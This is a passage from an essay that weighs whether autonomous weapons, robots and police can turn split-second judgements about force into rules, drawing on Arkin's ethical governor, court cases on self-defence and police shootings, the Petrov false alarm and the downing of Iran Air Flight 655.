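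They imagine a meter of a commander's remaining judgement that runs from 100 to 0. They say that a commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to zero, and that if she finishes well above it, she delegated too much. This seems risky, because it leaves little in reserve for a surprise in the evening. She would also have to estimate how much judgement she had left just when she was least able to judge.

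### The laws of war as constraints

Ronald Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, starts from the fact that states have already written down much of the morality of war, in treaties and in rules of engagement. A programmer therefore does not have to codify virtue, only to make the machine obey these texts. The philosopher Don Howard describes the design in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. In outline, it works like this:

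1. Before a mission, people load the relevant laws of war, the rules of engagement and the coordinates of protected places such as hospitals.
2. When the weapon is about to fire, the program checks the proposed shot against all of these constraints.
3. If the shot would violate any of them, or the program is unsure who the target is or whether a rule applies, it blocks the shot.
4. A human operator can override the block, but the program warns that the attack may be a war crime.

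This avoids part of McDowell's objection, because the program needs only a list of things it must not do, not the right action for every situation. Even an incomplete list can prevent some crimes, but anything it omits is still permitted. The bathing soldier was a lawful target, so the program would have allowed the shot unless somebody had thought to put shooting a bathing soldier on the list.

Arkin promises only a machine that behaves better than the average human soldier. His main evidence about soldiers is a study by the US Army's Surgeon General during the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to mistreating civilians, reported unpunished crimes by others and were often unsure what counted as a war crime. A machine feels no fear, hunger, tiredness or anger over a friend's death. It also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in doubtful cases where a soldier might reasonably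 shoot in self-defence. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly argues against banning autonomous weapons that comply with the laws of war about as well as people do.

Machines have to be compared with soldiers doing the same job. A machine that never fired would commit no war crimes, but no army would want it. The comparison should also cover the whole system, including the people who prepare it. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on it, because the hospital's coordinates would have been among the drone's constraints. But the American commander in Afghanistan said afterwards that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Arkin's drone, launched in the same hurry, might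 not have had the list either. Unlike the crew, though, it could have been programmed not to take off without one.

### How much harm is proportionate?

Some of the laws are much harder to encode than a set of coordinates. For example, an attack must be proportionate, which roughly means that the likely harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no sensor can measure whether harm is excessive. Critics of Arkin therefore say that he has only moved the moral judgement into the application of the rules. Hooker made the same point about moral rules in general.

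The distances in Arkin's simulations show why moral judgement is hard to put into rules. The 2,000-foot limit for a 500-pound bomb forbids dropping one 1,900 feet from a single shepherd but allows dropping one 2,100 feet from a crowded school. The rules also make an exception for critical targets, so whoever labels a target "critical" still has to answer the hardest question.

A better program could estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. To decide whether that number was excessive, it would need an exchange rate between civilian lives and military gains such as destroying a bridge, and the treaties do not provide one. A government could choose a rate for its weapons, as the designers of ACAS X did for collisions and alerts, and critics could then debate it openly. But choosing the rate would be a moral judgement, and a single rate might be wrong for a bridge whose military value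 lasted only until the next morning.

Howard replies that how finely a machine must distinguish depends on its job. A red cross on a hospital roof is easy to recognise. The British Brimstone missile, which can select its own targets within a set area, may need only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, while an automatic sentry at a checkpoint would need to make far finer distinctions. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, reaches a compatible conclusion in *Robots and respect*. He thinks using them against infantry in towns is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but he also thinks the usual criticisms do not show that machines are inherently unable to discriminate.

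Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. He and others want to supplement Arkin's constraints with neural networks that learn habits of moral response from experience, much as children do. Arkin objects that such a network could not justify its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict them. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and often rationalise their choices afterwards. The shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings support his point, but an army has far more experience of how soldiers go wrong than of how such networks would.

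Engineers could meet some of Arkin's concern by letting the network veto a shot but never authorise one that the written constraints forbid. The network might then block a shot at a bathing soldier even if nobody had thought to list that case. If it failed to recognise a hospital, the written constraint on the hospital's coordinates would still block the shot.

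## How does the law treat split-second decisions?

Most of the law on using force contains nothing as definite as a hospital's coordinates, which are easy to turn into a constraint for a machine. Judges and legislators have tried for centuries to say in advance what a person in danger may do, and they have had thousands of real cases to learn from. They have sometimes written fairly explicit rules, but English and American courts have kept asking whether the person acted reasonably.

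### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 30 miles per hour" is a rule, because legislators settle its content before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because courts decide what it requires case by case, after the event. A driver can follow the rule by checking the speedometer, but the rule forbids driving at 35 on an empty road with a dying passenger and allows 29 past a school in fog. A sensible judge applying the standard would get both cases right, but the driver would have to predict the judge's decision.

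The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between a rule and a standard should depend partly on how often a situation comes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good rule costs £1 million to work out and £1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs nothing to write but £21,000 a case to argue over. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 50 cases. Speeding is easily common enough to justify a rule, but a particular kind of knife fight may happen only once.

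Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, expected standards to become fixed rules as judges gained experience. In 1927 he tried to write a rule for drivers, after a train killed Goodman, a driver whose view of the crossing had been blocked by a building. Holmes held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, the Court heard the case of Pokora, a driver whose view had been blocked by parked railway wagons. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to his truck. The Court limited Holmes's rule and left such cases to juries.

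### The uplifted knife

Holmes had been warier of rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. United States* (1921). Brown was supervising excavation for a post office in Texas. There was evidence that a man called Hermes had twice attacked him with a knife and threatened that next time one of them would leave "in a black box". So Brown brought a pistol to work and left it in his coat. By Brown's account, Hermes came at him with a knife after they disagreed about which earth to remove. Brown retreated 20 or 25 feet to the coat and fired four shots, the last when Hermes was already on the ground.

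The trial judge told the jury that a person under attack must retreat if he can do so without risking death or serious injury, and the jury convicted Brown of murder. The Supreme Court reversed. Holmes complained that examples from early law tend to "ossify into specific rules", and held that a failure to retreat is only one circumstance for the jury to weigh. He wrote that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." Even the last shot could be lawful if it closely followed the others and Brown believed he was still fighting for his life.

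The government had a good argument for the retreat rule. If a man can escape safely, killing his attacker protects only his honour, and honour should not outweigh a life. Holmes did not really answer this, but argued that someone with a knife above him cannot stop to work out whether escape is safe. A jury has time to examine that question, but the person who has to follow the rule often doesn't.

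### "Honestly and instinctively"

The best-known English statement of the same idea comes from a Jamaican murder case, *Sigismund Palmer v The Queen*, decided by the Privy Council in London in November 1970 and reported in 1971. Palmer had gone with others to buy cannabis. A dispute broke out, some men chased the buyers, and a gunshot killed one of the pursuers. Palmer's lawyers argued that someone who is right to defend himself but uses too much force should be convicted of manslaughter, not murder. The Privy Council rejected the argument and his appeal, holding that self-defence either leads to an acquittal or fails.

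Lord Morris added that a person under attack "cannot weigh to a nicety the exact measure of his defensive action". If he did only what he "honestly and instinctively thought necessary" in a moment of unexpected anguish, that is "most potent evidence" that he acted reasonably. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime* still quotes this passage to prosecutors. Crimeline (2020), a podcast on criminal law, quotes Lord Morris's further remark that explaining the defence to a jury "requires no set words" or formula.

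Lord Morris treated instinct as evidence that force was reasonable, not as a substitute for reasonableness. This makes sense if people's instinctive responses to an attack are usually about right, but the shooting experiments give reason to doubt that they are. English law has a partial safeguard, because the jury must ask whether a reasonable person would think the force excessive, but the jury must judge this on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. A defendant who honestly mistook a telephone for a gun, perhaps because the man holding it was Black, is therefore judged as if it had been a gun.

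In 2008 Parliament put Lord Morris's words into a statute almost unchanged. Lawyers call this codification, but nobody could program "reasonable" into a machine from the text. Parliament later tried to set a firmer limit for householders, whose force against an intruder cannot be reasonable if it is "grossly disproportionate". The High Court (2016) considered that provision after prosecutors decided not to charge a householder who had seriously injured an intruder named Collins. It held that force within that limit is not automatically lawful, and that a jury must still ask whether it was reasonable.

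### A man in a hurry

American courts judge police officers by a similar standard, from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out again. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored the explanation, and his foot was broken during the encounter. Connor then learned that nothing had happened at the shop.

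The Supreme Court held that judges must ask whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. The Court gave these factors no order or weights, which makes them hard to turn into a fast-and-frugal tree, and it warned that reasonableness "is not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

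### Two seconds on a doorsill

Some appeals courts had nevertheless adopted something closer to a rule for police shootings. Under the "moment-of-threat" rule, a court asked only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led him to fire.

The traffic stop behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) lasted about two minutes. In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, pulled over a car with unpaid tolls. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026) describes the driver, Ashtian Barnes, as a 24-year-old Black man. Felix told him to get out, but Barnes restarted the engine and the car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill, shouted at Barnes not to move, and fired two shots into the car, although his head was above the roof and he could not see inside. He fired the first shot two seconds after jumping onto the sill.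 Barnes stopped the car before he died.

The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, when an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled for Felix. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court cannot consider all the circumstances "if it has put on chronological blinders", because earlier events can make the same ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent. She gave the example of a driver whose car had almost stopped when police shot him. The shooting was justified partly because he had just fled for five minutes, at times faster than 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away.

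A program that judged each video frame separately would repeat the lower courts' mistake of ignoring earlier events. A program that considered those events would be harder to write, because the Court did not list which ones matter. It also left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, such as jumping onto the car, should count against him. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by three others, stressed that Felix had no safe option, since letting Barnes go, chasing him or shooting at the tyres could each have killed someone.

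The case then went back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Judge Patrick Higginbotham had written in 2024 that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been allowed to consider everything that led up to it. Now that he could, he wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), which found the shooting reasonable. He relied heavily on Kavanaugh's account of the dangers, which may have changed his mind. The Cato Institute (2025), a think tank that had supported Barnes's mother, complained that the court had ruled without new briefing.

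Less than three months later, in *Ramirez v. Granado* (2025), a different Fifth Circuit panel ruled against an officer who had fatally shot a fleeing man, and sent the case back for further proceedings. In *Ramirez v. Granado* (2026), the full court voted nine to eight against rehearing the case. One dissenting judge said the man had jumped out of a car with a gun after a chase and a drive-by shooting. Another, James Ho, feared that officers would "stand by and watch" if the rules of engagement were "unclear and unknowable".

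The two cases differ in their facts, so the court may have been right both times. Higginbotham's change of mind is better evidence of the drawbacks of a standard, because he reached opposite conclusions about the same two minutes. Engineers training a machine on verdicts would have to choose which of his opinions to use.

### Do firmer rules change what officers do?

Police departments can set stricter rules than the courts do and enforce them through discipline. In August 1972 New York City's department restricted when its officers could fire, largely banned shooting at moving vehicles, and set up a board to review every shot. James Fyfe, a criminologist who had served in the department, found that the number of officers firing their guns each week fell by about 30 per cent. The number of officers killed or injured did not rise. The fall was largest in shootings where officers had the most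 choice, such as those at fleeing suspects, so the rules may have changed reactions to a sudden attack less. Fyfe could not separate the effect of the rules from that of the review board.

In 1985 the US Supreme Court ended a rule that let police in many states shoot any fleeing felon. Police have since needed good reason to think that the suspect is dangerous. Abraham Tennenbaum estimated in 1994 that killings by police fell by about 16 per cent after the decision. They also fell, though by less, in states whose laws already complied, which suggests either that departments everywhere became more careful or that something else also contributed. The new test requires more judgement than the old rule and is harder to apply, but officers killed fewer people under it because it allows them to shoot in fewer situations.

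A rule can also help by making officers stop and think earlier. In 2017 Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado compared the policies of many American police departments. Those that required a report whenever an officer pointed a gun at someone had lower rates of fatal shootings. This is only a correlation, and departments that adopt such a policy may be more careful in other ways.

New York's ban on firing at moving vehicles works like Edwards's minimum cloud ceiling. An officer who follows it doesn't have to judge, while hanging from a door, whether a shot will stop the car or send it into traffic. But the ban also wrongly forbids shooting at a driver who is using a lorry to kill pedestrians, and some departments have since added an exception for such attacks.

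### Would a machine deserve the same latitude?

Holmes and Lord Morris made allowances for people in danger because they are frightened and have no time to think. Neither reason transfers easily to a machine. As Keeling argued about cars, a machine's designers are not under that pressure, so a court can demand detached reflection from them. The Crown Prosecution Service tells householders that, as a general rule, the more fear they feel, the more force they can lawfully use. A machine feels no fear, so by that rule it would be allowed the least force.

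A machine also has no life to defend, which is one of Arkin's reasons for thinking that it could hold its fire. Its use of force could be defended only as protection of someone else. The retreat rule that Holmes thought unfair to Brown would suit a security robot quite well. The robot could measure the attacker's distance and speed, and if it misjudged its escape and was stabbed, nobody would have died.

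The law should still give machines some latitude, because fear is not the only cause of mistakes. In poor light, a telephone can look like a gun even on a good camera. English law judges a defendant on the facts as he believed them, but a court could not simply judge a machine on the facts as its sensors reported them, because a manufacturer could then escape blame by fitting a bad camera. The court would have to ask whether a carefully designed machine could have made the same mistake. It should also avoid judging the designers with hindsight.

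Looking only at the moment of threat would make even less sense for a machine than for Felix, because the most important decisions might have been made years earlier, when someone chose the machine's training examples or set its threshold for using force. The Supreme Court left open how to treat officers who help create the danger they face, and that question would come up in almost every case involving a machine.

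### The reasonable machine

A "reasonable machine" test would need a benchmark. The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that once a supplier has shown a machine to be safer than a reasonable person, courts should compare what it did with what a reasonable person would have done. He expected machines to eventually become the benchmark for people.

The outcome of a case can depend on what the machine is compared with. Suppose a security robot wrongly uses force in one encounter in 1,000, trained guards do so in one in 500, and the best rival robot in one in 5,000. The robot errs half as often as the guards but five times as often as its rival. Comparing it with guards would also excuse any bias that guards share. Under American product law, courts can instead consider whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. This test seems the best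 fit for a response that somebody had time to choose, although it applies to the designers more than to the machine.

Courts would also have to look beyond the single encounter, because a thousand copies of a robot will repeat a bad decision whenever the same conditions recur, while an officer may never repeat one. This strengthens Kaplow's case for working out a rule beforehand. Legislators who adopt a standard can leave the hard cases for a court to settle later, but the robot's designers can't, because the robot has to act during the encounter.

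### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Governments have mostly used standards for autonomous weapons too. The Pentagon's 2012 directive defines such a weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention (quoted in Kalpouzos, 2020, *Double Elevation*). The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the 2023 revision kept. Senior officials must also review most such weapons before development and again before use.

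"Appropriate" could mean many things. Kalpouzos describes a five-level scale by Sharkey. A person selects every target at the first level and chooses from several suggested by a program at the second. At the third, the program picks one target for a person to approve. At the fourth, a person has limited time to veto the program's choice, and at the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. Sharkey thinks only the first two levels, in which a person chooses the target, could be justified. The directive doesn't specify a level, and American diplomats have defended this by arguing that no single level suits every weapon. A commander's decision to release a weapon over a certain area might count as appropriate judgement.

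International talks have run into the same difficulty. In 2016 the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons set up a group of government experts in Geneva, but Shany and Shereshevsky explain in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that consensus on "meaningful human control" has been hard to reach. The group's recent drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open to interpretation as the American one. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a United Nations resolution urging the group to finish its work, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate allowed two sessions in 2026 before a review conference that November. It needed consensus, so a single state could block a text, and it could deliver at most a set of elements for a possible agreement, not a treaty.

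### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky argue for human control even if machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They point out that these laws permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. Orwell could lawfully have shot the man holding up his trousers, but he was also free not to. If a machine attacks every target the law allows, the permission becomes something like an instruction, and a war fought entirely within the law could become far more destructive.

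They value choice itself, even when the soldier spares someone on a whim. Having a choice lets the soldier remain more than a part in a machine, and it gives the person in the sights some hope that the outcome is still open. They think this supports a legal requirement for human control, based on human dignity and more easily found in human rights law than in the laws of war. But they concede that other considerations could override this requirement, particularly if machines greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that their argument would be weaker against a machine that held back as people sometimes do, although its designers would still have arranged its mercy.

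The appeal to hope is not very convincing, since the target of a long-range missile has little to hope for once someone has launched it. The argument also protects only a rather limited kind of choice. Shany and Shereshevsky are less troubled by software that recommends targets, because a soldier who always follows its advice remains formally free to refuse. But if he approves every recommendation, the people targeted are no better off than if the machine had fired by itself.

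### Judging by compliance alone

Other lawyers, including Kenneth Anderson, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli, have argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful, and perhaps preferable, if they follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. These laws are practical. They bind both sides equally, whichever started the war, because arguing about blame would lead to more suffering. On this view, if a weapon spares more civilians, it would be strange to reject it because of how it makes decisions. Soldiers' freedom also has a drawback, since it lets them act out of anger as well as pity.

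Suppose soldiers carrying out a hundred attacks spare three enemy soldiers out of mercy and unlawfully kill six civilians, while machines in the same attacks would spare none of the three and unlawfully kill one civilian. The machines clearly comply better with the law. Shany and Shereshevsky might also prefer the machines, if they thought saving five civilians was a large enough gain. Unlike their opponents, though, they give weight to the three acts of mercy in their own right, and they require more than a slight improvement before giving up human choice.

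Judging a machine by whether it obeys the law works less well if the laws assume that people will not do everything they permit. A speed limit of 30 outside a school can be safe enough because most drivers slow down in fog, but it would be too loose for a machine that always drove at 30. States could write tighter limits for machines, such as allowing them to attack tanks but not individual soldiers. That would have spared the man with the trousers without anyone having to define what was pitiable about him.

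## When is human instinct a good model for a machine?

Orwell held his fire on instinct when he saw a man holding up his trousers, but other soldiers acted on instinct and killed a child in a taxi in Iraq. A machine that copied soldiers would copy both instincts, so engineers should find out how good an instinct is before they encode it. In one incident in the 1980s, an officer rightly doubted a computer, but in another, a crew misread a computer that was right.

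### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, checking warnings from a new network of Soviet satellites. A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". Within minutes the computer had reported five American missiles and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov told headquarters that the system was malfunctioning. He knew he was right after 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

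The National Security Archive quotes Petrov as saying that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". But over the years he also gave reasons:

- He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.
- The satellite system was fairly new and he did not completely trust it, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports.
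- Ground radar had not confirmed a launch. It could detect missiles only some time after launch, but he thought it more reliable than the satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances, as he says in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

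A programmer could easily turn two of these reasons into a rule, such as "If the satellites report fewer than 100 missiles and ground radar sees none, report a probable false alarm." But waiting for radar gives up the extra warning time from the satellites. They were supposed to extend the time Soviet leaders had to react from perhaps 15 minutes to about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). An enemy who learned the threshold could also begin with a small attack on the command centres. Petrov's doubt about the 28 or 29 checks is harder to turn into a rule, because the programmer would need to know how many checks a real launch normally passes.

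Petrov's actual instructions were worse than this rule. He had to base his decision on the computer's readouts, and the radar operators were only a support service. He did better than those instructions, but that doesn't show he would have done better than a good rule.

None of his reasons identified the fault. Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused it. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite in a different position, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

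Petrov put his chances of being right at 50-50. He also told the BBC that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm. If so, a machine modelled on a typical officer would have raised it too.

Petrov probably did not prevent a war by himself. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, points out on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed the alarm. He argues that Soviet leaders would not have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on their territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that they would have waited for radar confirmation. On either account, the Soviet Union already had a rule that did not depend on one officer's instinct.

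American leaders also caught a similar mistake by following a written procedure. Someone had loaded a warning computer with a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack, and missile crews began preparing to launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* explains that the leaders discovered the error when they looked at the raw satellite data, a standard part of assessing a threat.

### Iran Air Flight 655

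On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter and, about seven minutes after takeoff, shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out. His team could compare the crew's account with tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which combined its radar and weapons:

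| | The ship's report afterwards | The tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,800 feet and falling | Nearly 13,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Military | Civilian |

One operator's equipment picked up the military signal early in the flight. He had left the equipment's range setting on the airport, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

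The inquiry never satisfactorily explained why four people thought the Airbus was descending. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject or distort information that does not fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes Fogarty's view that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The ship was turning so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. One officer kept pressing the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles, and a colleague's console sent more than 20 requests for permission.

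Cox (2018) gives a simpler explanation in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain William Rogers asked about 4474, he got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support, because it shows a crew member briefly calling up track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Both explanations could be true, since a crew that expected an attack would have had little reason to question the answer.

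Rogers had known about the aircraft for roughly four minutes and had less than a minute to make the final decision. The inquiry judged that he acted prudently on the information he had, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

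The standing guidance was also a problem. It required crews to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so a program that followed it exactly would have given the Airbus the same label. Crist ordered a correction. Crowe recommended that the ship's main display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which can be calculated simply by subtracting one altitude reading from another.

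Another American captain judged the same flight correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides, aimed his missile radar at it to see whether it would react, as a fighter probably would. It did not react or send out a fighter's radar signals, and it kept climbing, so Carlson concluded it was an airliner. Rogers also knew there were no radar signals, but reasoned that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Carlson didn't pass on his conclusion because he assumed the crew of the more advanced Vincennes had better information than he did.

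### The cases nobody remembers

Far more people have heard of Petrov than of Carlson, whose correct judgement changed nothing. Others must have made similar judgements that nobody recorded. American computers produced several false warnings of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, some because of worn-out chips, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Podvig writes that false alarms "happened all the time" on the Soviet side too.

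No real attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. Petrov's success therefore doesn't show that he was better than such an officer at telling false alarms from real attacks.

A count of successes can also mislead when real threats do occur. Suppose 10,000 people pass a guard, ten of them are armed, and the guard's bad feelings lead him to stop five of those ten. If he stopped only 100 people in all, he did far better than chance, since stopping 100 people at random would catch an armed person only about one time in ten. If he stopped 5,000, he did no better than chance. He has five successes in either case, so to judge him, an engineer would also need to know how many harmless people he stopped and how many armed ones he missed.

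Memory can distort even the cases that people do record. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially announced that the Airbus had been diving and outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed otherwise, so a machine trained on the crew's recollections would have learned from a dive that never happened.

### When to trust an expert

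Often nobody can count all the cases. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, suggest looking instead at how the expert acquired the intuition. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied and admired fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt confident when he made new ones.

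They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning cues that have a stable connection to what happens next. The person must also have plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, because intuitions that come from skill feel much the same as those that do not.

Their account supports the case for writing rules. They hold that valid cues must be specifiable "at least in principle", even if the expert cannot name them. So if an intuition is worth copying, there are cues behind it for an observer to find. But they also say that a child recognises a dog by valid cues, and nobody managed to write good rules for that.

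"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" argues that formulas have a clear advantage in two situations. When cues are weak, a formula detects them better than people do and applies them more consistently, as Meehl's work suggested. When the environment is almost perfectly predictable, people eventually lose concentration but machines don't, which is why many airports use driverless trains. Human intuition is therefore most valuable between these extremes, where the cues are good but not simple.

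### Fire commanders, drivers, police and soldiers

Fire commanders meet the conditions fairly well. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander who sends water to the wrong place soon sees the result. But Kahneman and Klein warn that people can be expert in one part of a job and not another. Their example is firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. Few firefighters have seen such a fire, and experience of ordinary fires could mislead them.

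The same test applies to drivers, though Kahneman and Klein do not discuss them. Drivers practise steering every day and get immediate feedback on it, but they have almost no practice at avoiding a head-on collision. Some of their feedback is also misleading. A driver can follow too closely for years without an accident, and each safe journey seems to confirm the habit. For following distance, a formula such as RSS is a better model than a driver's sense of what is safe.

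Police officers have plenty of practice at reading people but very little at deciding whether to shoot. An officer who lets someone go rarely learns whether that person was dangerous. An officer can also create the evidence for a hunch. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, an officer who treats a man as dangerous may frighten him into running, which then looks like proof. An officer could learn a racial bias this way, like the one in the shooting task, and never get the feedback that would correct it.

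War is harder to classify. Kahneman and Klein compare it with poker, in which good moves improve the chances of winning without guaranteeing it. But a poker player sees the result of a hand within minutes, while a soldier at a checkpoint seldom learns who was in a car he waved through. The enemy may also soon change tactics. The crew of the Vincennes had trained for air attacks, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* mentions an official complaint about the stress training of Aegis operators.

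Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found real expertise among people who interpret photographs but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Sullivan's job in the drone control room had elements of both. He may have been good at noticing what the figures were doing but worse at working out who they were, which is where he made his first mistake.

Petrov had no practice with real attacks, because there had never been one, so his gut feeling does not qualify as expert intuition. His reasons may still have been good, and anyone can examine his argument about the five missiles without trusting him.

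### Do people have a built-in advantage?

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras argue in War Room that American defence policy wrongly assumes that human intuition will always be superior. They think people use the word for three things:

- Metaphysical intuition is supposed access to truth through a spiritual source. Hill and Gerras reject it as a basis for policy because no test could ever count against it.
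- Evolutionary intuition consists of gut feelings and mental shortcuts that people inherited from their ancestors. These are often useful, but many are biased.
- Expert intuition can be excellent in the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe, but war rarely provides them, partly because people who make bad decisions may not live to learn from them.

Hill and Gerras want researchers to treat human superiority as a theory and test it, though they do not claim that machines are bound to be better. They add that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them. That is true of a drone that crashes in a simulator, but less true of one that kills a farmer whom everyone then records as an insurgent, because a machine needs accurate feedback as much as a soldier does.

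Their argument is also about machines in general, and part of it relies on recent systems that learn from very few examples. If they are right, a machine might match an expert's intuition, but that would not mean anyone could write the intuition as explicit rules.

James Johnson defends human command in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). The OODA loop is the American military strategist John Boyd's model of command, in which a commander repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. "Orientation" is the background of culture, experience and training through which the commander interprets what he observes. Johnson argues that machines lack this background and struggle when a war stops resembling their training data, which happens because enemies change the rules. People can instead look for the best explanation of something they have never seen. He also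 doubts that armies can safely leave even minor tactical decisions to machines, because these can have strategic consequences.

Machines have become much better at unfamiliar problems since 2022, which weakens his argument about novelty. Human intuition also works badly in new situations, because nobody has practised for them. Orientation can also mislead. An airliner looked like a fighter to Rogers and his crew because they knew that Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, that intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and that missiles had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

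Johnson is more convincing about questions such as when to step back from a crisis, or which national interests justify risking soldiers' lives. We cannot use Kahneman and Klein's test to decide whose intuition to trust on these questions, because no later event shows that an answer was correct. But they are questions for deliberation and politics, and commanders should not settle them by instinct either.

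### One reaction in thousands of machines

When engineers copy even a good instinct into a whole fleet, its failures can happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 human guards each make one serious mistake every 100 days, at random. About ten of them will make one on a typical day. Suppose instead that 1,000 identical machines make the mistake only in a certain kind of light, which occurs everywhere at once on one day in 100. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but 99 days pass without any and then all 1,000 machines fail together. An army could cope much better with ten failures a day than with 1,000 at once, and after 99 days without a mistake it might believe the machines were perfect.

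On the other hand, one correction to a program can fix every copy. After 1983, engineers changed the hardware and software of the Soviet warning system to filter out the rare reflections. Reviewers can also examine a program before anyone uses it. Nobody could have inspected Rogers's reaction in advance, but reviewers could have run hundreds of recorded airline flights through a program and asked why it never counted radar silence in an aircraft's favour.

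People also copy each other's errors. Three other crew members supported the operator who wrongly reported that the Airbus was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The operator repeated his report on a shared voice channel whenever it was free, and by the end he was shouting.

A second opinion helps most when it draws on a different source of data. Two programs that read data from the same satellite would both have reported five missiles in 1983. The later Soviet satellite helped because it observed from another angle.

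### Can a person step in?

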